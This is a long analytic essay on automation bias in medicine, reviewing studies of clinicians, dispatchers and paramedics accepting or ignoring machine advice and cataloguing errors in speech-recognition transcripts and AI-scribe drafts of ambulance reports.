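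With the software's help, the residents corrected a wrong diagnosis in 4.1% of cases and abandoned a right one in 1.5%. Their overall accuracy rose from 87.5% to 90.1%. The 1.5% is a share of all cases, but the software was wrong in only about 13% of them. If all the abandoned diagnoses came from those cases, the reversal rate was at least 1.5 ÷ 13, or about 12%. The residents had reported low confidence in the diagnoses they later changed, which suggests they mostly deferred to the software when they were already unsure.

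### How a tool can help and mislead

The fracture study shows both a net benefit and the signs of automation bias, as Skitka's simulator experiment did. The two can coexist because net benefit depends on all the cases and automation bias only on those with wrong advice. If *q* is the share of cases with wrong advice, then

average errors with the tool = (1 − *q*) × errors with right advice + *q* × errors with wrong advice

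In Lyell and colleagues' experiment, students made about 57 errors per 100 cases without alerts, 14 with correct alerts and 142 with faulty alerts, counting both missed dangers and wrongly omitted medicines. The last figure exceeds 100 because a student could make both errors in one case. At these rates, alerts would reduce total errors as long as fewer than about a third of cases had faulty alerts.

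If only 10% of cases had faulty alerts, students would make about 26 errors per 100 cases, less than half as many as they made without alerts. But about 14 of those errors would be in the ten cases with faulty alerts, where unaided students would have made only about six. The calculation assumes that students would respond to a rare faulty alert as they did to a common one. It also counts every error equally, although giving a potentially lethal drug is much worse than leaving out a minor one.

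Large trials provide better evidence of net benefit than these small experiments. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Swedish trial of more than 105,000 women in which radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 with standard reading. They correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups. Such a trial can justify using the software, but it does not measure how radiologists behave when the software is wrong.

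In a trial included in the same review, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians with access would probably have done better if they had relied on it more. Clinicians therefore don't always defer too much to machines, even though many accept particular pieces of bad advice.

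### Objections to the evidence

Most of the experiments used many planted errors. A quarter of the recommendations were wrong in the trauma study, as were 30% in the main part of the mammography study. In the prescribing experiment, the decision support was faulty in half of the cases where it was provided. A hospital might soon stop using a tool that failed so often.

This is a good reason not to treat the total harm in an experiment as a forecast, but a weaker reason to doubt that people accept wrong advice when they get it. Participants who see frequent errors have more chances to become suspicious, so clinicians could be less alert to a tool that seldom fails. Deployed software can also be wrong more often than its users might expect. Among patients whom the ECG programs diagnosed with the rhythm in question, the diagnosis was false for 9% in the Swedish study and 35% in Bogun and colleagues'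 study.

Another concern is that participants in simulations may not try very hard, because misreading a fictional case harms nobody and they have no patient to answer to. The ECG audits best address this concern, since those doctors were responsible for real patients, some of whom received drugs because of the errors. The audits don't compare aided with unaided performance, as the better experiments do. Together, the audits and experiments make it hard to dismiss the effect as something that occurs only in the laboratory, although they involve different people and tools.

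Among the studies collected in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found evidence of automation bias and four did not. Many of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they had no stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend, or gave experts tasks unlike their own work. Studies that gave experts familiar tasks found much weaker evidence or none. The survey suggests that much of the reported bias could come from participants who have no incentive to review the advice properly.

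That explanation does not fit the mammography study, in which radiologists read mammograms, and only partly fits the prescribing experiment, in which the students were close to starting work as junior doctors. But it fits the aneurysm and trauma results, and it is a reason to expect smaller effects among experienced clinicians doing their own jobs. *Augmentation or erosion?* concludes that the evidence of harm comes from single studies or studies with limited designs, and does not establish how large or lasting the harm is.

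### The range of results

The studies that also measured errors without machine advice allow a rough estimate of how many extra errors wrong advice causes. The table includes the four healthcare studies that Goddard pooled.

| Study and error | No advice | Wrong advice | Extra errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aneurysm study, very experienced readers: normal rating withheld | 37% | 37% | 0 |
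| Goddard's pooled studies: wrong decision | 42% | 54% | 12 |
| Primary care simulation: same wrong diagnosis as the AI | 40% | 57% | 17 |
| ECG experiment: unneeded heart procedure recommended | 10% | 30% | 20 |
| Lyell and colleagues: unsafe medicine missed | 49% | 78% | 29 |
| Aneurysm study, inexperienced readers: normal rating withheld | 37% | 77% | 40 |
| Lyell and colleagues: safe medicine left out | 7% | 64% | 57 |

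Averaging these figures would make little sense because the tasks and errors are so different. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. Reversal rates range from about 6% in the trauma study to roughly 34% among the general practitioners in Goddard's experiment. Rosbach and colleagues reported automation bias "in its purest form" at a rate of about 7%, although their pathologists generally did better with AI.

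Clinicians do therefore accept wrong advice from machines, but this does not establish a rate that can be applied to paramedics. Clinicians seem most likely to accept wrong advice when they are inexperienced or unsure, and least likely when they have already reached a view and can check the advice against something definite. An experienced paramedic reviewing a report may be certain which drug was given but unsure when the pain began, and so could be more likely to accept an error about the timing than one about the drug.

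Little of this research took place in emergency care. The ECG experiment tested emergency medicine residents at teaching conferences. The residents in the fracture study had no time limit and no patient waiting when they read X-rays from an emergency department. Only the trauma study combined emergency decisions, a countdown and deliberately wrong advice, but its participants worked online. None of the three studies included paramedics.

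## What time pressure and frequent alerts do to checking

The second premise is that emergency conditions make people more likely to accept wrong advice from a machine. The trauma experiment cannot test this, because every participant had the same 30 seconds to decide. A proper test would give people the same task under different time limits.

Rosbach and colleagues tested time pressure by asking pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, both alone and with an AI's estimates. In each condition, a countdown limited the experts to ten seconds per image for half of the images. The AI's estimates, including their errors, came from a working program.

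An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of genetic test. Time pressure made no difference to how often the experts abandoned a correct answer for the AI's wrong one, which happened in 19 of 280 judgments with the countdown and 19 of 280 without it.

Yet the experts relied on the AI more when they were hurried. In a statistical model of their final estimates, the weight on the AI's figure rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the weight on their own earlier figure fell from 0.57 to 0.50. A shift of that size can easily leave a yes-or-no result unchanged. An expert who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 30% would move to about 24.1% with the smaller weight on the AI and 24.8% with the larger one, both below the 25% line.

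When experts abandoned a correct answer, their new estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that time pressure makes automation bias more severe but not more frequent. But this comparison uses only 38 judgments, which varied widely, so the difference could be chance. Relying on the AI may also have reduced the effect of time pressure on the experts' accuracy. The countdown raised their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points when they worked without the AI, but only from 11.7 to 12.2 points when they worked with it.

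### Why the experiments disagree

In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (2009), participants looked for targets in a simulated drone mission with the help of an automated aid. Those with less time were more likely to depend on the aid, which improved their results when it was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not.

People with more time do not always make good use of a reliable aid. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* summarises earlier work by Rice and Keller, in which people with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Hurried people followed the aid and did at least as well as the aid alone.

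In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues (2009) found that people planning simulated military strikes used the automation more often when time ran short, but did not significantly change how they solved the problem.

By contrast, *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) found no sign that time pressure increases dependence on an automated aid. In the study, 45 novices looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of luggage, with either five or ten seconds per bag. They glimpsed the whole image, then uncovered it piece by piece with a mouse, so the researchers could measure how much of each bag they searched. In half of the trials, they had an aid that was right about 85% of the time.

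Participants were correct about 90% of the time with ten seconds and 84% with five. When a bag held no weapon, they searched less of it before clearing it if they were hurried, and also if they had the aid. The aid reduced searching by about as much at ten seconds as at five, so hurry did not make them more dependent on it.

Rieger and colleagues suggest that their result differs from earlier ones partly because other researchers set much harsher time limits, which may have left participants little choice but to follow the aid. They also point out that the luggage task was fairly easy. Participants were right 88.3% of the time on their own and 86.3% with the aid, so they had good reason not to depend on it too much.

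The effect of time pressure may also depend on when the advice arrives. In *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, Rieger and Manzey (2020) ran two luggage experiments with 4.5 or 9 seconds per bag. In one, the advice came before participants inspected the bag, and time pressure lowered their performance whether or not they had an aid. In the other, the advice came after their inspection, and time pressure harmed only those without an aid. Participants with the aid still mostly did worse than the aid alone, so they must have rejected some good advice.

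A paramedic sees the draft report before writing their own account. This only partly resembles the less protective order, because the paramedic has already seen the events the draft describes.

The earlier rule that a check is worth making when *p* × *d* × *H* > *c* helps explain why these experiments conflict. Hurry makes checking less worthwhile in two ways. It lowers *d*, the chance that a check reveals an error, because a quick check finds less. It also raises *c*, what the person gives up by checking, because they need those seconds for something else.

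People who don't check the machine's answer can adopt it, or they can leave it unread and go with their own first impression, since reading it takes time too. A hurried person will probably do whichever is quicker, and in emergency care that has often meant ignoring the machine.

### Alerts that emergency staff ignore

*Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues, reported that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. An override can be correct, since many alerts are wrong or irrelevant to the patient. But a clinician who is used to dismissing alerts may also dismiss one that matters.

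Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested software that alerted emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen to suspected cardiac arrests. The software analysed calls as they happened, estimated every second the probability that the patient's heart had stopped, and flagged the call if the probability passed a threshold. It showed a conspicuous warning on the dispatcher's main screen for a randomly chosen half of the flagged calls and only logged the warning for the rest. Dispatchers could ignore the warning, but if they heeded it, they were to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor at once.

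Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of 318 confirmed cardiac arrests when they could see the warning and 90.5% of 336 when they could not. This difference could be due to chance, but by a rough calculation the true gain could be up to about seven percentage points. Dispatchers took about 1.7 minutes to do so in both groups, although the warning appeared about 20 seconds sooner on average. The comparison included only arrests that the software had flagged, so dispatchers who could see the warning failed to recognise 22 arrests even though it was correct.

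Dispatchers had reason to doubt the warnings, because 82% of the warnings in the group that could see them were false. The software also did not explain its predictions, according to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* A dispatcher who wanted to check a warning presumably had to ask a frightened caller more questions.

Dispatchers may not have been right to disregard so many warnings. Blomberg and colleagues calculated that heeding every warning, in both groups, would have led dispatchers to recognise 54 more cardiac arrests. It would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, an increase of 2.7%. That is about 28 extra ambulances for each additional arrest recognised, which some services might accept.

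The trial provides little evidence on whether dispatchers over-trusted false warnings, because its main analysis excluded those warnings. Dispatchers may have sent some ambulances needlessly because of them. About 65% of the falsely flagged calls seem to have received the full cardiac arrest response, but this figure combines calls where dispatchers could see the warning with calls where it was hidden.

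Dispatchers also choose which ambulance to send, and some have software that can do this automatically. *Between Compliance and Complexity* (2026) found that dispatchers relied on such a system for simple events but increasingly chose ambulances themselves as events became more complex and demanding. Services buy decision support largely to help with difficult situations, but the dispatchers may have distrusted the system in those cases, or they may have known from experience that it handled them badly.

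Giving doctors in four Swiss emergency departments a diagnostic program made no detectable difference to their patients. In *Diagnoses supported by a computerised diagnostic decision support system versus conventional diagnoses*, Hautz, Marcin and colleagues report a trial in which the departments alternated between periods with and without the program. The trial included 1,204 adults with abdominal pain, fainting, unexplained fever or non-specific symptoms. Over the next 14 days, 18% of patients in each group had at least one sign of a poor diagnosis, such as a changed diagnosis, an unplanned return for care or death.

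This result could mean that doctors ignored the program, that it mostly confirmed what they already thought, or that its good and bad suggestions cancelled out. So although the trial is evidence against a large overall benefit or harm, it doesn't show how carefully doctors checked the program's suggestions.

Clinicians can also easily stop using a voluntary tool when their work does not depend on it, as two small pilots show. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* describes a one-month pilot with 28 senior physicians from nine specialties, including emergency medicine. Eighteen used the model every day, but five stopped after trying it. In *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine*, clinicians reported a median of 2.0 prompts per working day early in the pilot and 1.5 at the end, though the survey included partly different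 people each time.

### When accepting is the quickest course

Three features help distinguish when hurried people follow a machine from when they ignore it: how often it is wrong, how much effort it takes to ignore, and whether accepting its output finishes the task.

| Tool | How often it is wrong | What ignoring it involves | What accepting it achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest warning tested by Blomberg and colleagues | 82% of displayed warnings | Carrying on with the call | Starts an emergency response, with the call still to finish |
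| Luggage aid tested by Rieger and colleagues | 15% of bags | Searching the bag as usual | Gives an answer for that bag |
| Draft report | Varies with the software and the call | Writing the account oneself | Leaves little to do but sign |

Time pressure could make the same person dismiss an alert during a call and approve a draft report after it, without any change in how much they trust machines. Ignoring a cardiac arrest warning saves a dispatcher time, at least for the moment. Ignoring a draft takes a paramedic longer than signing it, because they then have to write the report from scratch.

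The effect of frequent exposure also depends on the error rate. Dispatchers who see mostly false warnings can learn to ignore them. Paramedics whose drafts are mostly right can learn to accept them without reading closely, because close reading seldom turns up an error.

A paramedic can correct a draft instead of signing it unchanged or discarding it. Correcting a wrong dose takes a few seconds. Most of the effort goes into reading all the correct statements to find the wrong one, and a hurried reviewer can skip that reading without anyone noticing.

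In the ambulance assignment study, however, dispatchers took over from the system in complex events, even though accepting its choice should have been quicker than choosing an ambulance by hand. Paramedics might likewise write their own narrative after a difficult resuscitation and leave routine falls to the software, which would protect some of the most important reports. But a dispatcher can see that an event is complex before deciding whether to use the system, while a paramedic cannot tell from the type of call whether the software has misheard a medicine. The report on a routine fall may contain an equally serious error.

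In its 2022 guidance on clinical decision support software, the US Food and Drug Administration also reasoned that automation bias increases when a situation calls for urgent action, because users lack time to consider other information. US law excludes some of this software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Under the 2022 guidance, software for time-critical decisions did not qualify for the exclusion. The agency replaced this guidance in January 2026.

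The experiments support part of the agency's 2022 reasoning. People check less when they have less time, but the Copenhagen trial shows that they do not always follow the machine as a result. The agency's guidance dealt with urgent decisions about patients. Writing a report after handover is not urgent in that sense, although the person reviewing the draft may be in just as much of a hurry.

### The paramedic after handover

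The most intense pressure of the call ends at handover, when hospital staff take over the patient's care. The paramedic then has to review the draft while the crew cleans and restocks the ambulance and waits for the next job. There is no time limit for checking each line. Time pressure in clinical work usually comes from the number of cases waiting, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge about pathology.

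The total time can still leave very little for each statement. Rosbach and colleagues created time pressure by allowing ten seconds per item. At that rate, a draft with 40 statements would take nearly seven minutes to check. A paramedic who has two minutes before the next call has three seconds for each statement. That is enough for many statements, such as the patient's sex or that he fell from a ladder. A list of medicines that the patient recited in the ambulance could take much longer to check, especially if the paramedic has to find it in the transcript or in handwritten notes.

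In the baggage-screening experiment by Rieger and colleagues, hurried participants cleared bags after a shorter search. Halving the time lowered accuracy by 9.4 percentage points on bags with a weapon and by 4.0 points on bags without one, so time pressure increased missed weapons more than false alarms. Approving a draft resembles clearing a bag, because both mean deciding that nothing is wrong. Hurried paramedics could similarly let more errors through while making few unnecessary corrections.

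Paramedics who are short of time might also look mainly where they expect errors. In the luggage experiment, 70% of the weapons were in the same quarter of the image. Participants with ten seconds found weapons equally well everywhere, but those with five seconds did about five points worse when the weapon was somewhere unexpected. A paramedic who knows that the software often gets drug names wrong may sensibly check those first, but then have no time left to notice that the draft records pain in the wrong hip.

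The next call can interrupt a review halfway through, which is a different problem from a short time limit. A paramedic who returns to the draft two hours later may not remember which lines they had checked. The luggage and pathology experiments showed people one image at a time without interruption, so they provide no estimate of this effect.

Fatigue could make paramedics check less or more carefully. Tired people may skim, but those who know they are tired may take more care over what they consider most important. During a call, that is the patient. After handover, a paramedic may double-check the drug doses and accept the rest of the narrative without checking it, or may treat the whole report as a lower priority.

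Time pressure can increase at the end of a shift. Under a deadline like San Francisco's, a crew that puts off its paperwork during a busy night may have several unfinished drafts when it wants to go home. Reviewing each draft straight after the call avoids this backlog but takes time that the next patient may need. Waiting for a quieter hour may give the paramedic more time for each report, but they will remember less of what the patient said.

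## The errors in ambulance transcripts and generated reports, and who could see them

A hurried review does damage only if it misses errors in the draft that a slower review would have found. The third premise is that machine-generated transcripts and reports contain errors that the text does not reveal. There is plenty of evidence of errors, but little of it comes from ambulances. Whether anyone could see them depends partly on how the text is worded and partly on what evidence remains after the call.

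### Speech recognition in a simulated ambulance

*Assessing the Effectiveness of Automatic Speech Recognition Technology in Emergency Medicine Settings* (Luo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested speech-recognition engines from Google, OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft on recordings of 40 training simulations. In each simulation, four to six working ambulance clinicians treated a mannequin in a laboratory that resembled the back of an ambulance. The patient was a 15-month-old with seizures, a one-month-old with low blood sugar or a four-year-old who had swallowed clonidine, a blood-pressure drug. People talked over one another, a distraught parent added to the noise, and a single microphone picked up everything.

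Professional transcribers wrote a reference text for each recording. The researchers then marked every passage that belonged in one of 23 fields of an ambulance record, found the closest phrase in each engine's transcript and scored it word by word. Their score, F1, combines precision (the share of words in the engine's phrase that are right) and recall (the share of the reference words that it contains):

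F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect match scores 1.

| Field | Passages | Google | OpenAI | Amazon | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergies | 21 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| Past medical history | 190 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Blood pressure | 158 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Medication | 457 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Treatment | 417 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
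| Pupils | 11 | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Airway | 14 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Average of all 23 fields | | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.57 |

Luo and colleagues emphasise the poor results for airway and pupils, but these come from only 14 and 11 passages. The scores for medication and treatment are almost as low and come from more than 400 passages each. An engine that misses a word such as "milliliters" scores lower even if it gets the drug right, so a score of 0.58 does not mean that 42% of the drugs were wrong. A phrase can also score well despite containing one wrong word that reverses its meaning.

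The researchers sorted the errors into three types. In a substitution, the engine wrote a different word, such as "diagnosis" for "cyanosis" (a blue tinge to the skin from lack of oxygen). In an approximation, it wrote something that sounded similar, such as "hypotension" for "hypertension". In a truncation, it dropped part of a word, so that "asystolic period", a time when the heart has stopped, became "systolic period".

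These types group errors by how they sound, not by how easily a reader would notice them. "Catnography" for "capnography" and "good chest wise" for "good chest rise" are plainly garbled. But one engine turned "clonidine" into "Klonopin", a brand-name seizure drug. A reviewer could easily accept "Klonopin" in a report about a sick child, and the error would mislead anyone trying to work out what the child had swallowed.

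### Why the word error rate says little

Most tests of speech recognition use a simpler measure:

word error rate = (substituted words + missing words + extra words) ÷ words spoken

Luo and colleagues report word error rates between 2.44 and 4.54 but give no formula. Neither way of reading these rates is credible, so they don't show how well the engines did. If the figures are ratios, they can exceed 1, because a transcript can contain any number of extra words. But the average recording had about 1,340 words, so a rate of 4.54 would mean about 6,100 errors, at least 4,700 of them extra words. If the figures are percentages, the transcripts were nearly perfect, which the field scores rule out.

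Even when calculated correctly, word error rate counts a missing "not" as no more serious than a missing "the". In *WER is Unaware* (2025), Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues challenge its use as the standard measure for clinical conversations. They had clinicians label the clinical impact of each discrepancy instead. *Real-Time Mobile Video Analytics for Pre-arrival Emergency Medical Services* (2025) tested 12 speech models on 480 conversations between bystanders and ambulance staff, and similarly concluded that researchers need to check separately whether the transcripts capture the symptoms.

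### Newer engines

Luo and colleagues chose their engines in April 2023, and speech recognition has improved since then. *Benchmarking speech-to-text robustness in noisy emergency medical dialogues* (Moser, Stanic and Sariyar, 2025) tested six German-language systems on 99 synthetic emergency dialogues mixed with four kinds of background noise at five volumes. Compared with the quietest setting, noise slightly louder than the speech raised the word error rate by about 20 percentage points and the error rate for diagnoses, procedures and drug names by 17 points.

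Noise from a crowded public building degraded the transcripts more than noise from inside an ambulance. Crowd noise sometimes turned "intravenous" into "intranasal", which is also a real way of giving a drug. Yet the loudest noise lowered a standard measure of similarity in meaning by only 0.04, so a transcript can keep the general sense of a conversation and still get a crucial word wrong. The test used computer-generated voices that did not hesitate, slur or cry out in pain, so real calls could be harder to transcribe.

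Cai, Holmes and Bowen (2026), in *Clinical Concept-Based Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Model Pipelines*, tested more recent systems for use in trauma care in New Zealand. The best engine had a word error rate of about 0.13, compared with about 0.06 for professional human transcribers according to the review *For the record*. Every engine made clinically important errors. Using a language model, GPT-5.5, to correct the transcripts raised the F1 score for clinical terms by up to 0.13.

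This kind of correction should reduce the number of errors, but it may make the remaining ones harder to see. A garbled phrase alerts a reviewer to a bad stretch of audio, and a model that restores it to "good chest rise" removes that warning. Luo and colleagues suggest that a model could also change "hypertensive" to "hypotensive" when the blood pressure in the transcript is low. That works if the number is right. If the engine got the number wrong and the word right, the model would replace the correct word and remove the contradiction that might have exposed the error.

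### Words that nobody said

Speech recognisers can also produce whole phrases that nobody said. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* summarises research on Whisper, OpenAI's speech-recognition program, which is more likely to invent text when nobody is speaking or when someone articulates poorly. Both are common on ambulance calls. Crews fall silent while they feel for a pulse, and a patient having a stroke may slur their words.

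About 38% of the passages Whisper invented contained something explicitly harmful, such as violence, sexual innuendo or an offensive stereotype. This is a share of the inventions rather than of all transcripts, so it does not show how often a paramedic would encounter one. In a report about a fall from a ladder, a bland invention, such as an extra symptom, would be much easier to miss than a violent sentence.

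Transcripts can also omit things people said. According to the review *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, systems from Google and Amazon got sounds such as "mm-hm" (yes) and "uh-uh" (no) wrong more than 90% of the time, usually by dropping or distorting them. If a paramedic asks the man with the hip injury whether he takes blood thinners and he answers "mm-hm", the transcript may contain the question but no answer. The report that a language model generates from it would then either leave the matter out or contain a guess.

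### What AI scribes write

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) found a case of such guessing when they audited three commercial AI scribes for *One note in three*. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer to a question about allergies was inaudible. The scribe's note recorded a definite allergy to aspirin, which could lead a doctor to withhold an important treatment for a heart attack.

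The August 2026 audit ran the same 142 consultations through all three products and obtained 565 notes. Of the consultations, 57 were British ones between real clinicians and actors, 45 were American clinic visits, and 40 were scenarios the researchers wrote. An AI model searched every note for possible errors. Two models from different developers then compared each important possible error with the full transcript, with instructions to reject the error if they could reasonably defend the note. A third model settled disagreements.

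At least one error survived this process in 177 notes (31.3%). A physician on the research team checked 21 of the surviving findings and confirmed 20, and an independent clinician confirmed all 12 in another sample.

Two of the three products described physical examinations in notes of telephone consultations, where no examination could have taken place. These findings came from ten consultations, and Fox and colleagues give no rate because they could not tell how many of the others took place remotely. The errors matter for ambulance work because the two English ambulance services that have tried scribes began with telephone assessments, and a crew or hospital might later rely on such a finding.

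In another consultation, the clinician proposed a thumb splint (a spica) and immediately corrected this: "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". Two products recorded the splint as treatment the patient had received. This is a single case, so it shows that the error can occur but not how often. Ambulance crews also change their minds aloud, for instance when a medic asks for one drug and then decides on another.

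The scribes had no access to patient records, which in normal use might supply a name, sex and date. Excluding the errors in which a scribe invented an identity or a date lowers the share of affected notes to 24.8%. An ambulance crew may not have the patient's records either, especially if the patient is unconscious and alone.

### How the count depends on the reviewer

The figure of one note in three reflects a deliberately strict definition of an error. Fox and colleagues took 115 of the notes and had one of the same models review the same candidate errors again, flagging anything that a reasonable reviewer would want to correct, however minor. It upheld 79.0% of the candidates, up from 9.3%, and the share of notes with at least one error rose from 28% to 97%. The choice of model also mattered, as the other developer's model found errors in 55% of the notes under the strict definition.

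The true figure is probably higher than the strict one. The two clinicians also reviewed 13 candidate errors that the models had rated important but rejected, and judged all 13 to be real. However, the clinicians accepted almost everything they saw, so they may have been inclined to agree. A service that compares vendors' error rates needs to know what each vendor counted, because the differences may reflect the counting more than the products.

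The same problem affects the count of omissions. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, 2025) reports a simulation in which medical residents and researchers read aloud from scripts of 11 real clinic visits while one of two commercial scribes listened. The residents then reviewed the 44 notes and found 127 errors, spread across 31 of them (70%). Omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's.

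In the audit by Fox and colleagues, left-out facts made up only 23% of the verified errors. This doesn't show that those scribes left out less, because the strict reviewers upheld 25% of the candidate errors for invented content but only 6% of those for left-out facts. A reviewer can check whether a statement appears in a transcript, but has to judge whether a missing fact belonged in the note. The results are closer as a share of notes. Fox and colleagues found a left-out fact in 15% of notes, and they cite 18% from a trial in working clinics.

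In that trial, reported in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026), more than 80% of the notes had no significant errors, but a few had errors that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. The physicians assessed notes of their own consultations, so the count excludes any errors they missed. *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025) has the same limitation because it analyses clinicians' feedback, which can include only the errors they noticed. The clinicians complained of fabricated histories, statements attributed to the wrong person and missing plans.

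### Filling in an ambulance record

In *Assessment and Integration of Large Language Models*, Bai, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied a task closer to ambulance reporting than writing clinic notes. They gave language models the human-made transcripts of the same 40 ambulance simulations and asked them to fill in the fields of a record. They then combined the output of four models, choosing for each field the answer that agreed best with the others. Given a few examples, the combined system reached a typical F1 score of 0.81, but only 0.54 for medication. Three ambulance experts reviewed the results from four recordings and also found that the system most often missed information about medication and treatment.

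The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which newer ones have since overtaken, so today's error rates could be much lower. The study is still useful because it separates the models' errors from speech recognition errors. The models worked from professional transcripts, so better speech recognition alone would not have fixed the record.

Language models can also invent numbers. Developers in Taiwan tested one that organised nurses' handover notes, and *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation* reports that it sometimes produced an average body temperature that was not in the source record. The developers tightened the model's instructions and required nurses to confirm every note, but they considered the remaining risk unacceptable. They stopped using the model for vital signs and displayed the original readings instead.

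### Mistakes that the software inherits

A draft can also accurately record a speaker's mistake. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues, 2026) tested two AI scribes on five scripted consultations between an English-speaking clinician and a Spanish-speaking patient, with 20 deliberate mistakes by the interpreter. One scribe carried 11 of the mistakes (55%) into its notes and the other carried 12 (60%).

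Mistakes in interpreting the patient's words were much more likely to end up in the notes. One scribe reproduced eight of the ten and the other reproduced all ten, compared with three and two of the ten mistakes in interpreting the clinician's words. The first scribe twice recovered what the patient had said, apparently from the Spanish. But when the clinician asked about black stools or bright red blood, the interpreter mentioned only the red blood, and the patient said no. Both scribes' notes recorded that the patient had denied both symptoms.

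The clinician in that consultation would remember asking about black stools and hearing "no", so the note would seem correct. A paramedic who relies on a patient's daughter to interpret is in the same position.

### Four ways an error can come to light

How a mistake could be detected matters more to a reviewer than whether the speech recogniser, the language model or a person made it. The mistake may be evident from the text itself, someone's memory of the call, or a recording or log from the time, or there may be nothing left that would reveal it.

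Consider the man who fell from the ladder, in an invented version of his call. In the ambulance, the paramedic gives him 50 micrograms of fentanyl, a strong painkiller. His wife mentions that she felt dizzy that morning. He says he is allergic to penicillin. Nobody listens to his chest. The software produces this draft:

"Patient fell eight feet from a ladder and has pain in his right hip. He reports feeling dizzy this morning. Lungs clear on both sides. Crew gave fentanyl 50 mg intravenously. Vital signs stable."

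The paramedic reviews it six hours and several calls later. By then they remember the conversation with the wife, but neither they nor their crewmate remembers the allergy or whether the crewmate listened to the man's lungs.

| Error | What could expose it | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose: 50 mg instead of 50 micrograms | The text, because the dose is a thousand times too high | Anyone who knows the drug |
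| Swapped speaker: the wife's dizziness becomes the patient's | Memory of who said it | The paramedic |
| Left-out allergy to penicillin | A recording of the journey | Anyone who can play it and thinks to do so |
| Invented normal finding: "lungs clear" | Nothing that anyone kept | Nobody |

Naming the wrong speaker could affect the man's care, because dizziness before a fall may lead doctors to look for a heart problem. The error also makes the story more coherent, so a reader who was not there has no reason to question it.

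A recording would not show whether the lungs were clear, or even whether the crew had checked, because listening to a chest makes little noise. Other evidence suggests that microphones miss much of a crew's work. In *EgoEMS* (2025), a collection of filmed emergency simulations, software using only audio was just 38% accurate at identifying what a responder was doing. The researchers thought this was probably because responders did not consistently say what they were doing.

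Errors of the same type can fall into different classes. A dose of 100 micrograms in the draft would look ordinary, and only memory or a drug log could expose the error. A wrong pulse rate might be easy to find by checking the monitor's log, but the log would not show when the pain started. The published errors vary in the same way. One scribe in the audit by Fox and colleagues recorded a temperature of 13.7°C, which any clinician would question. But even a full recording could not correct the invented aspirin allergy, because the patient's answer was inaudible.

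The records a service keeps can therefore determine who is able to spot an error. The Seattle pilot keeps a transcript but no audio. The crew could find the penicillin allergy in the transcript if the language model left it out of the report, but if the speech recogniser missed the word, they could recover it only if someone had written it down. Expert reviewers for Bai and colleagues found that between a third and a half of the corrections to medication, treatment and airway entries stemmed from transcription errors. Bai and colleagues consider access to the original audio essential for this reason.

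Narratives that software generates from the fields of a chart can also remove evidence of errors. Stark (2025), in *Lost in Translation*, describes a common slip in which a crew member selects "IO" (into the bone) instead of "IV" (into a vein) as the route for a drug. Medics who write their own narrative may describe the route correctly, so someone could notice that it contradicts the chart. A generated narrative takes the route from the chart, so there is no contradiction to notice. Stark also saw a generated narrative that changed the patient's gender partway through, an error that a reader could detect from the text alone.

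The examples show that all four classes of error exist, but nobody knows how common each is in ambulance reports, because none of these studies sorted errors by what could expose them. How often reviewers catch even the visible errors is a separate question.

### Why a wrong alert is easier to check

A clinician can usually compare an alert with the patient. If software warns that the man with the hip injury is going into shock, the paramedic can feel his pulse, look at his skin and measure his blood pressure again. These checks produce new evidence, and the paramedic can repeat them if the results are unclear.

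A report describes what has already happened, so it can be hard to check. The patient is often in hospital by the time the paramedic reads the draft, and a new blood pressure reading can't confirm the one taken at the house. Some entries are easy to check while the patient is still present, such as the penicillin allergy, which a single question would settle. Some alerts are also hard to check, because the Copenhagen dispatchers could not see the patient when the software flagged a possible cardiac arrest.

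This difference limits what the experiments on alerts can predict. In the prescribing study by Lyell and colleagues, the drug reference could expose every faulty alert, so any student who followed one could have avoided the error by checking. Paramedics will sometimes have no way to check an entry, so they could sign more wrong entries than those experiments suggest while showing less automation bias.

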